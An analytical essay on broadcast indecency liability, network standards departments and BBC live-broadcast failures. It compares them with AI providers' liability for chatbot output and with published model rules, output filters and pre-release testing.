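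The Third Circuit accepted that the doctrine can cover speech. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court had held a newspaper publisher liable for a reporter's knowing falsehoods. But it rejected the FCC's reliance on control alone. It applied a list of factors that the Supreme Court had used in 1989 to decide whether a sculptor was an employee, and found that most of them pointed away from employment:

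- CBS hired the performers for one short show and could not assign them more work.
- Jackson and Timberlake hired their own choreographers and dancers, and CBS had no part in the choice.
- They received a lump sum and publicity, with no salary or employee benefits.
- CBS said it had paid no employment tax on them, and the FCC did not contradict this.

CBS's right to approve the performance favoured treating the performers as employees, but they had devised their own choreography and had some say over costumes and set. The court added that, on the FCC's approach, a band playing one song on a talk show would become the broadcaster's employee, and a busy band would have dozens of employers a year. The court's view seems to fit how entertainers work. It also means that a network can reduce its liability by hiring outsiders, a problem the FCC's next argument addressed.

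### The duty that a licensee cannot delegate

A duty is non-delegable if the person who owes it remains answerable for a breach even after hiring someone else to perform it. The FCC said that a licensee's duties to operate in the public interest and to avoid indecent broadcasts are non-delegable, citing its own earlier decisions. In a 1972 case, a consulting engineer's bad advice had led a station to break the terms on which it could broadcast before sunrise. In a 2002 case, a contractor had failed to monitor the warning light on an antenna tower. The FCC held the licensee liable in both cases.

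The Third Circuit had no quarrel with those decisions. It saw good reasons for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, in the running of a station. Broadcasters can control their own operations, and a softer rule might make them less vigilant. But it refused to extend the principle from towers and transmitters to what performers say or do. Its argument ran as follows:

1. The Supreme Court held in 1959 that a state may not convict a bookseller of dealing in obscene books without proof of a guilty state of mind, because a stricter rule would discourage the sale of lawful books too.
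2. Indecency, unlike obscenity, has some constitutional protection, so the government cannot need less proof to punish it.
3. It makes no difference that the FCC imposes fines and not prison sentences, since the fear of a money penalty can also deter lawful speech.
4. The FCC must therefore prove a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call scienter, before it punishes a licensee for a contractor's expression. The non-delegable duty dispenses with that proof.

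The third step is probably the weakest. The FCC later argued that Congress had always kept the civil penalties for indecency separate from the criminal ones, and the Supreme Court said much the same in a footnote to Pacifica. But that argument mainly concerns how much fault the agency must prove. It does not show that the agency can impose penalties without proving fault.

The FCC's choice of whom to fine is also hard to reconcile with a duty that comes with the licence. According to the Justice Department's *FCC v. CBS Corp* (2008), the government's request for Supreme Court review, independently owned CBS affiliates also carried the show live, but the FCC fined only the stations that CBS owned. The affiliates held licences too, so if the licence alone created the liability, they would have owed the same fine.

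### Warnings and recklessness

The FCC's remaining argument was that CBS itself had ignored warnings. Jackson's choreographer had publicly predicted "some shocking moments", and the National Football League had raised concerns about the script. CBS said that it had taken the choreographer's remark as ordinary show-business exaggeration and a hint about the surprise guest, and that after the remark appeared it had checked Jackson's costume and set up the sound delay.

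The Third Circuit considered recklessness the minimum level of fault that the Constitution requires here. A broadcaster is reckless if it takes an unjustifiably high risk that is known or obvious, and negligent if it takes less care than it should. Under this standard, a licensee that tries to control a live show and fails is not liable if its mistakes were only negligent. The "diligent or reasonable" test that the FCC applied to Fox was stricter, because a careless network would fail it.

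The standard still gives broadcasters a reason to use a delay. The court said that failing to use available delay technology on a live show "may, depending on the circumstances, constitute recklessness", and mentioned a San Francisco station as a possible example. The guests on the station's live morning show were two men whose act consisted of manipulating their genitals. The station knew they were naked under their capes, and its staff urged them to demonstrate.

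The CBS case was harder, and the court could not decide it. Much depended on whether a picture delay was available in February 2004, and both sides made assertions about this with very little evidence. The court held that the FCC should have produced evidence of its availability, because the FCC had to prove recklessness.

### What the 2011 judgment kept

In May 2009 the Supreme Court vacated this judgment, cancelling its legal effect, and told the Third Circuit to reconsider the case in light of the first Fox ruling. On 2 November 2011 the Third Circuit struck down the fine again, by two votes to one. None of the 2008 reasoning on the three theories of liability survived as law. The majority reissued only selected parts of the old opinion and declined to readopt its discussion of the required state of mind, which it said had been unnecessary.

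The reissued opinion, reproduced in TheWrap's *Full Appeals Court Ruling on Super Bowl Fine* (2011), still mentions the three theories when it introduces the case, but then goes from the FCC's change of policy straight to a short conclusion. It omits the findings that the performers were contractors, that the non-delegable duty cannot extend to their expression, and that recklessness is the minimum. Corn-Revere and London (2011), in *3rd Circuit Reaffirms Rejection of FCC's “Fleeting Images” Policy*, confirm that the court "excised" them. Both were CBS's lawyers in the case and had every reason to claim as much of the 2008 victory as they could. The majority did not say that the earlier reasoning was wrong, so a lawyer may still borrow the argument, but no court has to follow it.

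The court threw out the fine because CBS had not had fair notice. The FCC did not announce its stricter policy until the Golden Globes order, a month after the Super Bowl. The agency replied that its earlier leniency had covered only fleeting words, never pictures, so the legal dispute involved the same division between sound and picture as the delay. The majority found no such distinction in the FCC's history. The agency had used identical form letters to reject complaints about nudity and about language. The indecency statute mentions only "language", so the FCC could apply it to pictures only by treating them like words.

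Nobody asked a higher court to rule on the liability theories. The government's 2008 petition raised only the change of policy, as did the rehearing request the FCC (2011) filed that December. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2012. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in a statement reproduced by FindLaw that he was "not so sure" about the finding that the agency had changed its policy.

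By 2011 the FCC had stopped arguing the employee theory and the non-delegable duty, according to the dissent by Judge Anthony Scirica, who had written the 2008 opinion. In a brief to the court, the FCC (2010) argued that the fine rested in substance on a finding of recklessness. Both sides now agreed that the agency had to prove some guilty state of mind, but they disagreed about what would suffice. CBS said that it was liable only if it knew that the show would contain indecent material and intended to break the rule. The FCC said it was enough that the network had disregarded a risk so obvious that it should have known of it.

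Scirica sided with the FCC on this point. He thought a test based on actual knowledge would encourage broadcasters to remain deliberately ignorant and to air live events without a delay, and might also let them escape the rule by using contractors. He would not have upheld the fine either, but would have sent the case back for the FCC to apply the right standard.

### A model's unscripted answer under each theory

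These theories apply to AI only by analogy, not under present law. If a chatbot gives an ordinary user an obscene answer that nobody at the provider wrote, saw or wanted, the provider is in roughly the same position as CBS. The outcome depends on whether the model is more like an employee, a contractor or a piece of the station's equipment.

Under the factors from the sculptor case, a model looks more like an employee than Jackson did. The provider trains it, writes its standing instructions, owns the computers it runs on and can give it unlimited further work. The factors concerning payment, benefits and tax don't apply. But an employer is liable for a wrong that the employee committed, and in speech cases that wrong can depend on what the employee knew, as it did with the newspaper reporter. The law does not treat a model as a person who can commit a wrong, and there is no settled way to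 establish what it knew, so the comparison does not provide a basis for holding the provider liable as an employer.

The contractor comparison suits companies better than models, because a model has no business of its own and cannot turn down a job. A shop that puts another company's chatbot on its website has hired an outside supplier, much as CBS hired Jackson. The 2008 reasoning would protect the shop if it had no reason to expect trouble, and any claim would have to be against the model's supplier. Scirica's worry applies here too, because a business could avoid responsibility for its chatbot's output by hiring a small, poorly funded supplier.

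Equipment is the closest match to an AI model. The provider owns the model, maintains it and can switch it off, so the court's reason for strict liability over towers and transmitters applies at least as well to a model as to a warning light. But a model, unlike a warning light, produces sentences, and the court required proof of fault for expression because a company liable for every word will also suppress lawful ones. That risk exists even if a model has no free-speech rights, because users lose the lawful answers.

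A regulator could respect both reasons by holding the provider strictly liable for keeping its output filter running, as the FCC does with tower lights, but requiring proof of recklessness before punishing it for an individual answer that gets past the filter. A provider would then be liable if its filter had been off for a day, even if nothing harmful came out, but not if a well-maintained filter missed one answer.

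The theories also differ in how they treat a provider that has a filter:

| Ground of liability | Which harmful answers count | Does having a filter excuse the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately offering the service (the FCC dropped this ground in 2006) | All of them | No |
| Employee's act | All that the model gives in the course of its assigned work | No |
| Non-delegable duty | All of them, even from another company's model | No |
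| Reckless failure to take precautions | Those that result from ignoring a known or obvious risk | Usually, if the filter suits the risk |

Only the last ground gives a provider credit for the filter itself. Under the others, the provider is liable for whatever gets through, but it still has a strong reason to install a filter. Suppose a chatbot would give 1,000 harmful answers a year without a filter, and the law imposes a $27,500 fine for each. The provider would owe $27.5 million. A filter that stops 95% of those answers would reduce the fines to $1.375 million. One that stops 99% would save another $1.1 million, so the provider also has a reason to keep improving its filter.

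A recklessness rule gives a provider much less incentive to make that second improvement, because at 95% it is probably already safe from liability. But the rule also reduces overblocking. Under strict liability, a harmful answer costs the provider $27,500 and a wrongly blocked one perhaps annoys a customer, so the provider will block whatever looks doubtful. China's chatbot rules are closer to strict liability. Recklessness seems the better rule for indecency, where one answer does little harm and the boundary is unclear. The case for strict liability is stronger where a single answer could do grave harm and little lawful speech lies close to the line.

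A recklessness rule must also define what counts as knowing about a risk. Under the test CBS proposed, a provider that never examined its model would be safer from liability than one that tested it thoroughly and recorded every failure. Scirica's version removes that advantage, because an obvious risk counts whether or not the company looked for it. His version would also weaken a defence like the one CBS offered for its pictures. A provider that filters its chatbot's text but releases an unfiltered image generator could hardly call the risk unforeseeable after the Super Bowl, and image filters are already on the market.

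## Network standards departments and the written rules for AI models

The person at the delay button has a few seconds to act, so they must already know the rules for what to cut. At an American network, the standards department writes those rules, applies them to each programme and often operates the button during live broadcasts. AI companies now publish written rules for how their models should answer and test models against them before release. The two sets of rules are similar, but a standards editor can usually read a script in advance, which is not possible with a model's answers to users.

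### From script to broadcast

American networks mostly keep their standards as internal documents, unlike the BBC, which publishes its editorial guidelines. Before an awards show, a standards editor reads the draft script and sends the producers notes, asking them to drop a word, soften a joke or change a costume. The producers can argue, and the two sides often settle on a substitute. The editor then attends rehearsals, because a script does not show gestures, camera angles or clothes. During the show, a colleague watches, ready to press the delay button. If an act looks too risky to air live even with a delay, the network can tape it beforehand, as Fox began to do after the Billboard awards.

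Each of these steps has gaps. Nicole Richie's scripted lines contained euphemisms but no forbidden words, so a vocabulary check would have passed them. Janet Jackson said afterwards that the decision to add a costume reveal to the end of the Super Bowl halftime show came after the final rehearsal, so reviewers could not have caught it there.

Networks also rate a live programme before it airs. Fox's policy was to give any programme containing the F-word a TV-MA rating, for mature audiences, but it rated the 2003 Billboard show on the content it expected to air. According to the FCC, the show carried the much milder TV-PG, which appeared on screen only at the start and once in the middle of the two-hour broadcast.

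After the FCC tightened its policy, Fox's network increased its standards staff by 70% at a cost of $1,026,000, according to Fox Television Stations, CBS, NBC Universal and NBC Telemundo's *Joint Comments* (2006). If that is a yearly figure and the new and existing staff cost the same per person, the enlarged department cost about $2.5 million a year, less than a sixth of Fox's estimate for staffing broadcast delays at its own stations. Reviewing scripts is cheaper because one editor's note covers every station that carries the programme, while somebody has to watch each live broadcast from beginning to end.

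### The Television Code

Stations were masking words long before they had a common rulebook. A media historian, writing in The Conversation in 2023, traces the practice to a 1921 speech on WJZ in Newark, New Jersey, by Olga Petrova, a vaudeville actress who campaigned for birth control. The station's managers feared that she would break a federal law against distributing obscene material, which then included information about contraception. Their engineers set up a phonograph to cover her words with music and used it several times.

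Television broadcasters wrote joint rules thirty years later. Their trade association, now called the National Association of Broadcasters, adopted the Television Code in December 1951, and it took effect the following March. They were under political pressure to hurry because Senator William Benton had proposed a citizens' board to report to Congress on the quality of programmes. The code covered language, crime, sex, children's programmes and the number of minutes of advertising in an hour. It banned profanity and vulgarity even if only part of the audience would understand it. It also told stations to watch for innocent words that had acquired a bad meaning, which would have led an editor to catch the candy-bar song.

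Stations that subscribed could display the Seal of Good Practice on screen. A review board could withdraw the seal but had no other real penalty. In 1959 some stations lost or gave up the seal because they would not drop commercials for Preparation H, a haemorrhoid treatment, and they kept broadcasting. Even so, about two thirds of commercial stations subscribed by the late 1970s.

The code was voluntary, but the government sometimes influenced it. In 1975, after FCC chairman Richard Wiley had pressed the networks to act, the association reserved the early evening for programmes suitable for the whole family. Writers and producers sued, and in 1976 a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by coercing the industry. An appeals court set that ruling aside three years later for procedural reasons, so the case did not settle when official encouragement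 turns a private rule into censorship.

The code ended because of its advertising rules. In 1979 the Justice Department sued the association, arguing that competitors had agreed to limit the supply of commercial time, which kept its price up. One rule barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute, so a company with two small products had to buy more time than it wanted. In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene held that this rule was illegal in itself, without a trial of its effects. The association settled the rest of the case that year and abolished the code in January 1983. No court in the antitrust case had found fault with the rules on language or violence, but they were abolished with the rest of the code, and each network then relied on its own standards.

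AI companies that want common rules could run into the same antitrust law. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping for voluntary slowdowns until companies have established "shared safety bars". An agreement on what a chatbot must never explain would probably be legal, since it does little to restrict competition. An agreement to slow down is closer to the broadcasters' limits on advertising time, because rivals would be agreeing to offer customers less.

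### Stricter than the law

Stations may air indecent language between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but the networks mostly don't. When the FCC asked about this in 2006, Fox said it generally barred the F-word and the S-word at every hour, and CBS said much the same. NBC generally kept both words off "The Tonight Show". ABC had just cut the F-word from a report about the actor Mark Wahlberg on its late-night news programme "Nightline".

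Networks censor themselves mainly for commercial reasons. Advertisers do not want their products next to material that draws complaints. Affiliates can refuse to air a programme, and the network then loses their viewers. There was also a political motive. According to The Conversation, networks that wanted less regulation hoped to show that they could censor themselves.

The FCC cited the networks' own late-night bans on the two words as evidence that the words offended community standards, and so as support for finding Richie's remarks indecent at 8 p.m. The inference is weak, because a network may ban a word to keep one nervous advertiser, which shows little about what the average viewer finds patently offensive. But the precedent is awkward for any company that publishes rules stricter than the law. A regulator or plaintiff could cite those rules as proof of what a careful company does,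 which gives the company a reason to keep them vague.

Commercial pressure does not always encourage restraint, either. Jerry Springer, whose daytime talk show was famous for its fights, found that guests who needed bleeping raised his ratings. His show followed the rules on vocabulary but made the bleeps part of the entertainment. Media researchers have found that a bleep draws attention to the word it covers and leads audiences to overestimate how much swearing they have heard.

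### "Saving Private Ryan"

Steven Spielberg's 1998 film Saving Private Ryan follows American soldiers who swear throughout the Normandy landings and the fighting that follows. ABC showed it uncut on Veterans Day in 2001 and 2002 without penalty. The network scheduled it again, during the restricted hours, for 11 November 2004, eight months after the FCC's Golden Globes order on single expletives. Spielberg's agreement with ABC did not allow cuts, so affiliates had to air the film uncut or not at all.

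Some stations asked the FCC for a ruling in advance. The FCC declined, because approving or rejecting a programme before broadcast would be censorship. ABC's parent company, Disney, offered to pay any fines but could not protect a station's licence. About 65 of roughly 225 affiliates aired a different programme.

In February 2005 the FCC rejected the complaints against the stations that had aired the film. It found that the language was integral to a realistic picture of men in combat, that cutting it would have weakened the work, and that ABC had clearly warned viewers. The FCC had earlier found the same word gratuitous when it was used in the Golden Globes broadcast.

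The rule had therefore become something like "no F-word before 10 p.m. unless the work needs it", and people can disagree about what a work needs. In March 2006 the FCC proposed a $15,000 fine against a public station in California for airing "The Blues: Godfathers and Sons", a documentary in which musicians swore during interviews. Musicians' own speech seems to matter at least as much to a documentary about them as invented dialogue does to a war film. The appeals court in New York made the same point when it struck down the entire policy in 2010.

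The 65 affiliates dropped a lawful programme because they could not predict how the FCC would apply its exception. They had known every word of the film weeks ahead, so a longer delay or better staff would have made no difference. An AI company's output filter could likewise recognise every expletive and still block too much if the people who set it up did not know which uses the rules allow.

### The published rules for AI models

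OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, issued its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. The Spec sets out how the company wants its models to follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them and behave safely. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The commentary *Anthropic is Reading Asimov* describes it as 23,000 words long and closer to a code of ethics than a constitution. The constitution is written primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as written mainly for people. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 for six weeks of public comment. Tilo reports that the company promised a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide its models from 2027.

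All three companies write their own rules, as networks do, but they consult more widely. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, dozens have contributed text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. At Anthropic, a small team led by the philosopher Amanda Askell wrote the constitution, with comments from outside experts and Claude models. Microsoft consulted specialists in law, ethics and linguistics and held focus groups with the public. None of the three has given an outside body even the weak power that the Television Code's review board had to declare that a company no longer complies.

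The written rules for AI models differ most from broadcast standards in who can overrule them. At a network, a senior executive can overrule the standards editor and an affiliate can refuse a programme, but viewers cannot change anything. OpenAI divides its rules into hard rules and defaults. Neither users nor the developers who build products on its models can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious physical harm, illegality and attempts to undermine the ranking of instructions. Defaults are the model's best guess at what people want, and users and developers can change them. A request for help with a bomb fails no matter who makes it, but a user who asks for an insulting comic "roast" can have one, despite a default against abuse. Anthropic similarly has a short list of absolute prohibitions and many behaviours that business customers and users can adjust within limits. A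 broadcaster cannot offer such defaults, because one viewer's consent to swearing does not cover everyone else who is watching.

A standards department can check compliance by comparing the finished programme with its notes, and viewers report what it missed. OpenAI measures compliance by sampling. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The company reported broad improvement from model to model, but acknowledged that a small part of the gain came from judging older models by newer rules. The usefulness of such tests depends heavily on how hard the examples are. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a detailed review of an earlier version, complained that many of the examples in the document itself came from a "most convenient world". OpenAI describes its examples as usually close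 to a difficult boundary.

After a breach, a network can cut the words from later broadcasts, add precautions or stop booking the performer. Fox did the first two after Richie's remarks, though the FCC noted that Fox did not claim to have taken any action against her. OpenAI treats training that teaches a model to behave contrary to the Spec as a serious bug, and corrects either the model or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right, because a breach can reveal a bad rule. But a company can also end a breach by changing the rule to permit it, so publication matters because it lets anyone compare the old text with the new.

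OpenAI also aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models can do, so a gap between the two is normal. This is a reasonable way to run an engineering project, and outsiders can use the public Spec to judge whether odd behaviour is a fault. But it is a weaker promise than the broadcasters' seal, which meant to viewers that a station was already following the code.

### Rules for answers nobody has written

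A standards editor who approves a recorded drama knows every word that will air, but an AI company has to approve a model when almost none of its answers exist yet. OpenAI compares its position to that of a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to fill the gaps. It adds that training cannot cover every situation users will create, and that a model may learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then go wrong when the situation changes.

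Testing before release takes the place of script review, but it yields a probability and not an approved text. Suppose testers check N answers, chosen at random, and find no breach. The highest breach rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ N.

Even if a model breaks no rules in 3,000 test answers, its true breach rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a provider that delivers ten million answers a day would have 10,000 breaches a day. To be confident of no more than ten a day, it would need about three million test answers without a breach. No standards department could read that many. Another model could grade them, but it would make mistakes too. The calculation also assumes that test questions resemble real ones. Some users look for requests that the testers did not think of, so the breach rate in use is likely to be higher.

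Rules that depend on context are harder to apply than numerical limits. ABC's editors could watch "Saving Private Ryan" and see that it was a serious war film, but a model usually has only the user's word. OpenAI notes that the model rarely has information about the user's full situation, what the user intends to do with an answer, or what other safeguards exist. Anybody can claim to be writing a novel, so an exception for artistic need is easy to abuse.

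A company that can't verify a user's claim can ask what would happen if it were false. If a user lies about needing swearing soldiers for a war novel, the result is some bad language that the user asked for, but if the lie is about needing a working explosive, somebody may die. The company can therefore allow the swearing and refuse the recipe without finding out who is telling the truth. OpenAI's division between defaults and hard rules broadly follows this principle, and it works better than the FCC's test of what a work needs, which depended on officials' taste. The principle is less helpful for questions about medicines or computer security, where the same answer protects one user and helps another to do harm.

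The comparison with script review also makes the networks' control look slightly stronger than it was. A guest on a live show can depart from the script, so the editor is trying to predict unwritten words too. An AI company has an advantage here because it can rehearse a model millions of times, which no network could do with Richie. It can also copy the decision to tape a risky act by having people write and approve fixed replies for a few foreseeable situations, such as a user mentioning suicide. But a fixed reply takes no account of what the user has just said, so a company can use it only where a predictable answer matters more than a responsive one.

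The companies combine written rules with other controls. Microsoft's draft refers to classifiers (programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden kinds), monitoring and incident response operating alongside the code, and OpenAI stresses that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. Networks do the same for live television, where an editor who has read the script still assigns someone to the delay button. An AI provider can rarely do without such controls, as a network can when it airs a recorded drama, because nearly everything its model produces is unscripted.

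## The BBC at Glastonbury and the BAFTAs, 2025 and 2026: delay without detection or decision

Written rules help a live broadcast only if somebody on duty notices a breach and responds in time. Fox's operator had five seconds to do so. The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, had about two hours on 22 February 2026, when it recorded the British Academy of Film and Television Arts (BAFTA) film awards and showed them later that evening, but it still broadcast a racial slur. The previous June, it had streamed a set from the Glastonbury music festival with no delay. Staff noticed the offensive words within seconds but let the stream continue.

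### The BAFTA ceremony

John Davidson, a Scottish campaigner, has Tourette's syndrome, a neurological condition that causes involuntary movements and sounds, which in his case can include swearing and slurs. He was at the ceremony because his life had inspired the film "I Swear". Prolific North's *“A genuine mistake” BBC responds to broadcast of racial slur at BAFTAs* quotes at length a letter to MPs from Tim Davie, then the BBC's director-general, describing what BAFTA and the BBC had agreed when they discussed his attendance. BAFTA would brief the audience, and the host, Alan Cumming, would have lines ready. The editors would bleep the strongest language or lower the sound, keeping as much of the ceremony as they could, but would cut any racial tic and any swearing aimed at a person in the room.

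These were good rules. The BBC had foreseen the exact risk and decided what to do about it. The evening then went as follows:

1. While the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting the first award, Davidson involuntarily shouted the N-word. Nobody in the editing truck outside heard it on the live feed.
2. About ten minutes later he shouted it again, as Wunmi Mosaku accepted the award for best supporting actress. The team heard it and cut it immediately.
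3. The truck then began to receive reports, some from BAFTA, that somebody had shouted a slur. The editors had just removed one and assumed that the reports were about that.
4. BBC One showed the ceremony with the first slur still in it.
5. Viewers pointed this out. The team on site believed that nobody could make out the word, and the recording stayed on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, overnight.
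6. At about 9.30 the next morning the BBC decided to remove it. The programme went offline at 11.47.

The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit, which handles complaints that programme-makers have not settled, published its finding in April. According to STV News' *BBC breached editorial standards over BAFTAs racial slur* (2026), the unit found that the BBC had breached its standards by broadcasting the word, failing to edit it out during the delay, and leaving it on iPlayer until morning. It considered the broadcast unintentional because the first slur was so indistinct that the team might well not have recognised it, and because the same people had promptly cut the second, so they had no reason to leave the first in.

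The second reason is good evidence that the editors were honest, but not that the system was sound. Catching the second slur made things worse, because the team could assume that every warning about the first referred to the one they had already caught. Besides BAFTA's warnings, Warner Bros, the studio behind Jordan and Lindo's film "Sinners", is understood to have asked for the language to be removed, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. If one of these messages had named the award or the minute, the editors would probably have gone back to look.

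The unit called the overnight delay "a serious mistake", partly because people who came to iPlayer already knowing about the word were more likely to hear it. The timing of complaints to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, fits that reasoning. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, reports 129 complaints by 2 March, of which two arrived on the day of the broadcast and 80 the day after. Complaints always lag behind a programme, so these figures are only suggestive. But if knowing about a word makes it easier to hear, an editor told to replay the first award and listen for a slur would have had a far better chance of catching it than a team hearing the show once while also trimming speeches to fit the slot.

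That trimming also led some viewers to complain of censorship, because the editors had cut the words "Free Palestine" from the director Akinola Davies Jr's acceptance speech. The complaints unit accepted that the cut was for time, according to Screen Daily (2026). A long delay invites this suspicion, since viewers who learn that a broadcaster had two hours to edit will assume that every inclusion and cut was deliberate.

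Kate Phillips, the BBC's chief content officer, promised better risk assessment before live events, agreed routes for escalating problems, a review of how staff monitor what goes to air, and a reminder to teams of how and when to take programmes off iPlayer. An independent review for BAFTA (2026) found similar faults on the organiser's side, including early warning signs that nobody passed on and no clear chain of command on the night. Davidson had asked why he was sitting near a microphone. At the next ceremony he will watch from a separate space, according to TMZ's *Tourette's Activist John Davidson to Watch BAFTA Separately After N-Word Outburst* (2026). This reduces the risk before any editor has to listen for it, but it puts the burden on the guest, when moving a microphone would have taken almost no effort.

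### The Glastonbury live stream

On 28 June 2025 the lead singer of Bob Vylan, a British punk-rap duo, led a Glastonbury crowd in chants of "Death, death to the IDF", meaning the Israeli military. The BBC streamed the set live on iPlayer.

Senior BBC commissioning and editorial staff met on 10 June 2025 to consider the risks of streaming Glastonbury live, according to Complete Music Update's *BBC Glasto team had authority to cut Bob Vylan stream says chief* (2025). They decided to record the set by Kneecap, an Irish rap group that had displayed political messages at a festival in California, and check it before releasing it on demand. They rated seven other acts, including Bob Vylan, as high risk but suitable for live streaming. If problems arose, staff were to put language or content warnings on the stream, "without the need for a delay", according to the BBC's later statement in RTÉ's *BBC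 will not air 'high-risk' performances live*.

The BBC had plenty of staff at the festival, 550 according to Jewish News' *BBC staff who had authority to cut Bob Vylan livestream*. Most were camera crew, technicians and producers, but they included compliance staff, who check that output follows the rules. Some people on site had the authority to cut the stream, and they could consult the BBC's editorial policy team in Salford and its lawyers. Staff also noticed the problem at once. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a warning about very strong and discriminatory language appeared within seconds.

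Accounts differ somewhat on why the stream continued. The BBC said in its statement that monitors escalated several issues, that warnings appeared twice, and that the editorial team decided not to cut the feed. *BBC boss was at Glastonbury during Bob Vylan’s ‘death to IDF’ chant* (Silver, 2025) cites a Telegraph report that nobody discussed removing the stream at the time. A BBC source told LBC that taking it down was not as simple as pressing a button. Davie told MPs that staff did have that option but, because disciplinary proceedings were under way, declined to say whether they had discussed it.

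The plan probably explains most of why staff left the stream running. The meeting on 10 June had named warnings as the remedy, so staff who put up a warning had done what the plan required. Davie told MPs, in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), that very experienced people "read it as harm and offence", put up warnings and did not pull the stream. He treated this as a misreading of something plainly antisemitic. But when the complaints unit ruled in September, it upheld the complaints under the BBC's guidelines on harm and offence. The staff had applied the right category but lacked a rule for when harm and offence is bad enough to stop a broadcast. The BBC seems to have agreed that they needed one, because Davie's letter to MPs in July promised more practical guidance on the threshold for withdrawing a live stream.

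Judging the set was harder than noticing the words. Jewish News' *BBC’s Executive Complaints Unit* reports that the unit held that "Free Palestine" and "From the river to the sea" could be expressions of support for a Palestinian state. It found the chant about the IDF more problematic, though aimed at an institution and not at an ethnic or religious group. An earlier passage was decisive. In it, the singer abused a former record-company boss and referred to "Zionists", which the unit found evoked a stereotype about Jewish influence in entertainment. It concluded that the act, "taken in the round", could fairly be called antisemitic. The unit did not find that the act incited crime, and The Independent's *Bob Vylan broadcast breached BBC standards, investigation finds* adds that the unit cleared the BBC of breaching impartiality. The duo said they were not for the death of Jews, Arabs or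 any other group and wanted to dismantle a "violent military machine".

An output filter that assessed each sentence of this set separately would probably have passed some of the material that decided the case. To reach the unit's conclusion, a filter would need to assess each line in the context of the earlier conversation. It would also need a rule for content that becomes unacceptable only through accumulation, an issue the unit had more than two months to consider.

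The BBC took hours to withdraw the footage here as well. Davie, who was at the festival, heard about the chant at around 5 p.m. and ordered the BBC not to offer the set on demand. The Music Network reported that the live feed stayed up until after 8 p.m. while staff worked on a "technical solution".

The BBC then announced that it would no longer stream high-risk music acts live and would keep editorial policy advisers on site at major festivals. Davie told MPs that such acts would go on a delay. The BAFTA team therefore had a delay and, according to Davie's letter, an adviser on site. The BBC had corrected the poor judgement under time pressure that Glastonbury exposed, but the BAFTA broadcast failed because the team did not hear what it needed to cut.

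### Noticing, judging, acting and withdrawing

A delay gives staff time, but they still have to notice the material, judge it against the rules, and act before it airs. If any of those steps fails, somebody has to withdraw the copies that remain.

| Step | BAFTAs, first slur | BAFTAs, second slur | Glastonbury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Truck missed it; others reported it | Immediate | Within seconds |
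| Judging | Clear rule, never applied that evening | Clear rule, applied | No clear threshold for cutting |
| Acting | No cut | Cut before broadcast | Two warnings, stream continued |
| Withdrawing | Offline at 11.47 the next morning | Not needed | Feed up until after 8 p.m. |

Suppose, with invented figures, that staff notice 90% of breaches, judge 90% of those correctly, and cut 80% of those in time. They stop

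0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648,

or about 65% of breaches. If a longer delay lets them cut every breach they have noticed and judged correctly, the figure rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Nearly one breach in five still airs, no matter how long the delay. Extra time raises the other two percentages only if staff use it to listen again or to consult someone, and in the BAFTA truck nobody did so for the first slur. A five-second delay at Glastonbury would probably have put the same warning on the screen five seconds sooner, relative to the chant.

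An AI provider can apply the same arithmetic to its output filter. Holding back a whole answer gives the filter more text to analyse, which may improve detection and decisions, but it does not help with a phrase the filter cannot recognise or a category that has no threshold. The BAFTA case also suggests that a provider should attach each user report to one specific answer and keep the report open until someone has looked at that answer, because it is easy to confuse the reported failure with a similar one that staff fixed the same day.

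Withdrawing content is harder for an AI provider than for a broadcaster. The BBC had one recording to remove and still took more than two hours to remove it after deciding to. An AI answer may survive in the user's chat history, in a link shared with friends and in a business customer's records. Other users may also receive the same advice in different words, which a search for the original text will not find. The practical response is to prepare and test removal tools in advance, which the BBC evidently had not done well enough for either event.

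### Ofcom's Broadcasting Code

Ofcom judges broadcasters after the event and, like the FCC, does not approve programmes in advance. Its Broadcasting Code binds all Ofcom licensees and also covers the BBC's television, radio and on-demand programmes.

Under the Code, a broadcaster may air offensive material if the context justifies it. Context includes the programme's purpose, the channel, the hour, the likely audience, its expectations and any warning it had. On television, the most offensive language must not air before the watershed, which runs from 9 p.m. to 5.30 a.m. After 9 p.m. the broadcaster still needs a justification for offence, whereas an American station needs none for indecency after 10 p.m. The Code has no general exemption for live programmes. In practice Ofcom considers what precautions the broadcaster took and how promptly it apologised, which is close to the "diligent or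 reasonable" question that the FCC put to Fox.

Audiences also care about context. Ofcom's *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language* (2026) reports that viewers and listeners find discriminatory language more of a problem than swearing, and the BBC's plan for the BAFTAs made the same distinction. The research behind Ofcom's report, Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), organises its results around what was broadcast, how, who said it and why. Davidson is blameless on the last two counts, since he could not help what he shouted, but the complaints unit still found no editorial justification for broadcasting the word. A viewer can excuse the speaker and blame the broadcaster. Likewise, a model's lack of harmful intent has no bearing on whether the company was right to release its answer.

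Ofcom can take months to rule on a broadcast. In July 2020 the BBC used the N-word in reports about an alleged racist attack, at 6.30 p.m. and again at 10.30 p.m. Ofcom's *Points West* (2021) dealt with the case the following March. The sanction in Ofcom's *Decision* (2025), for a documentary that failed to disclose its narrator's family background, came almost ten months after the broadcast.

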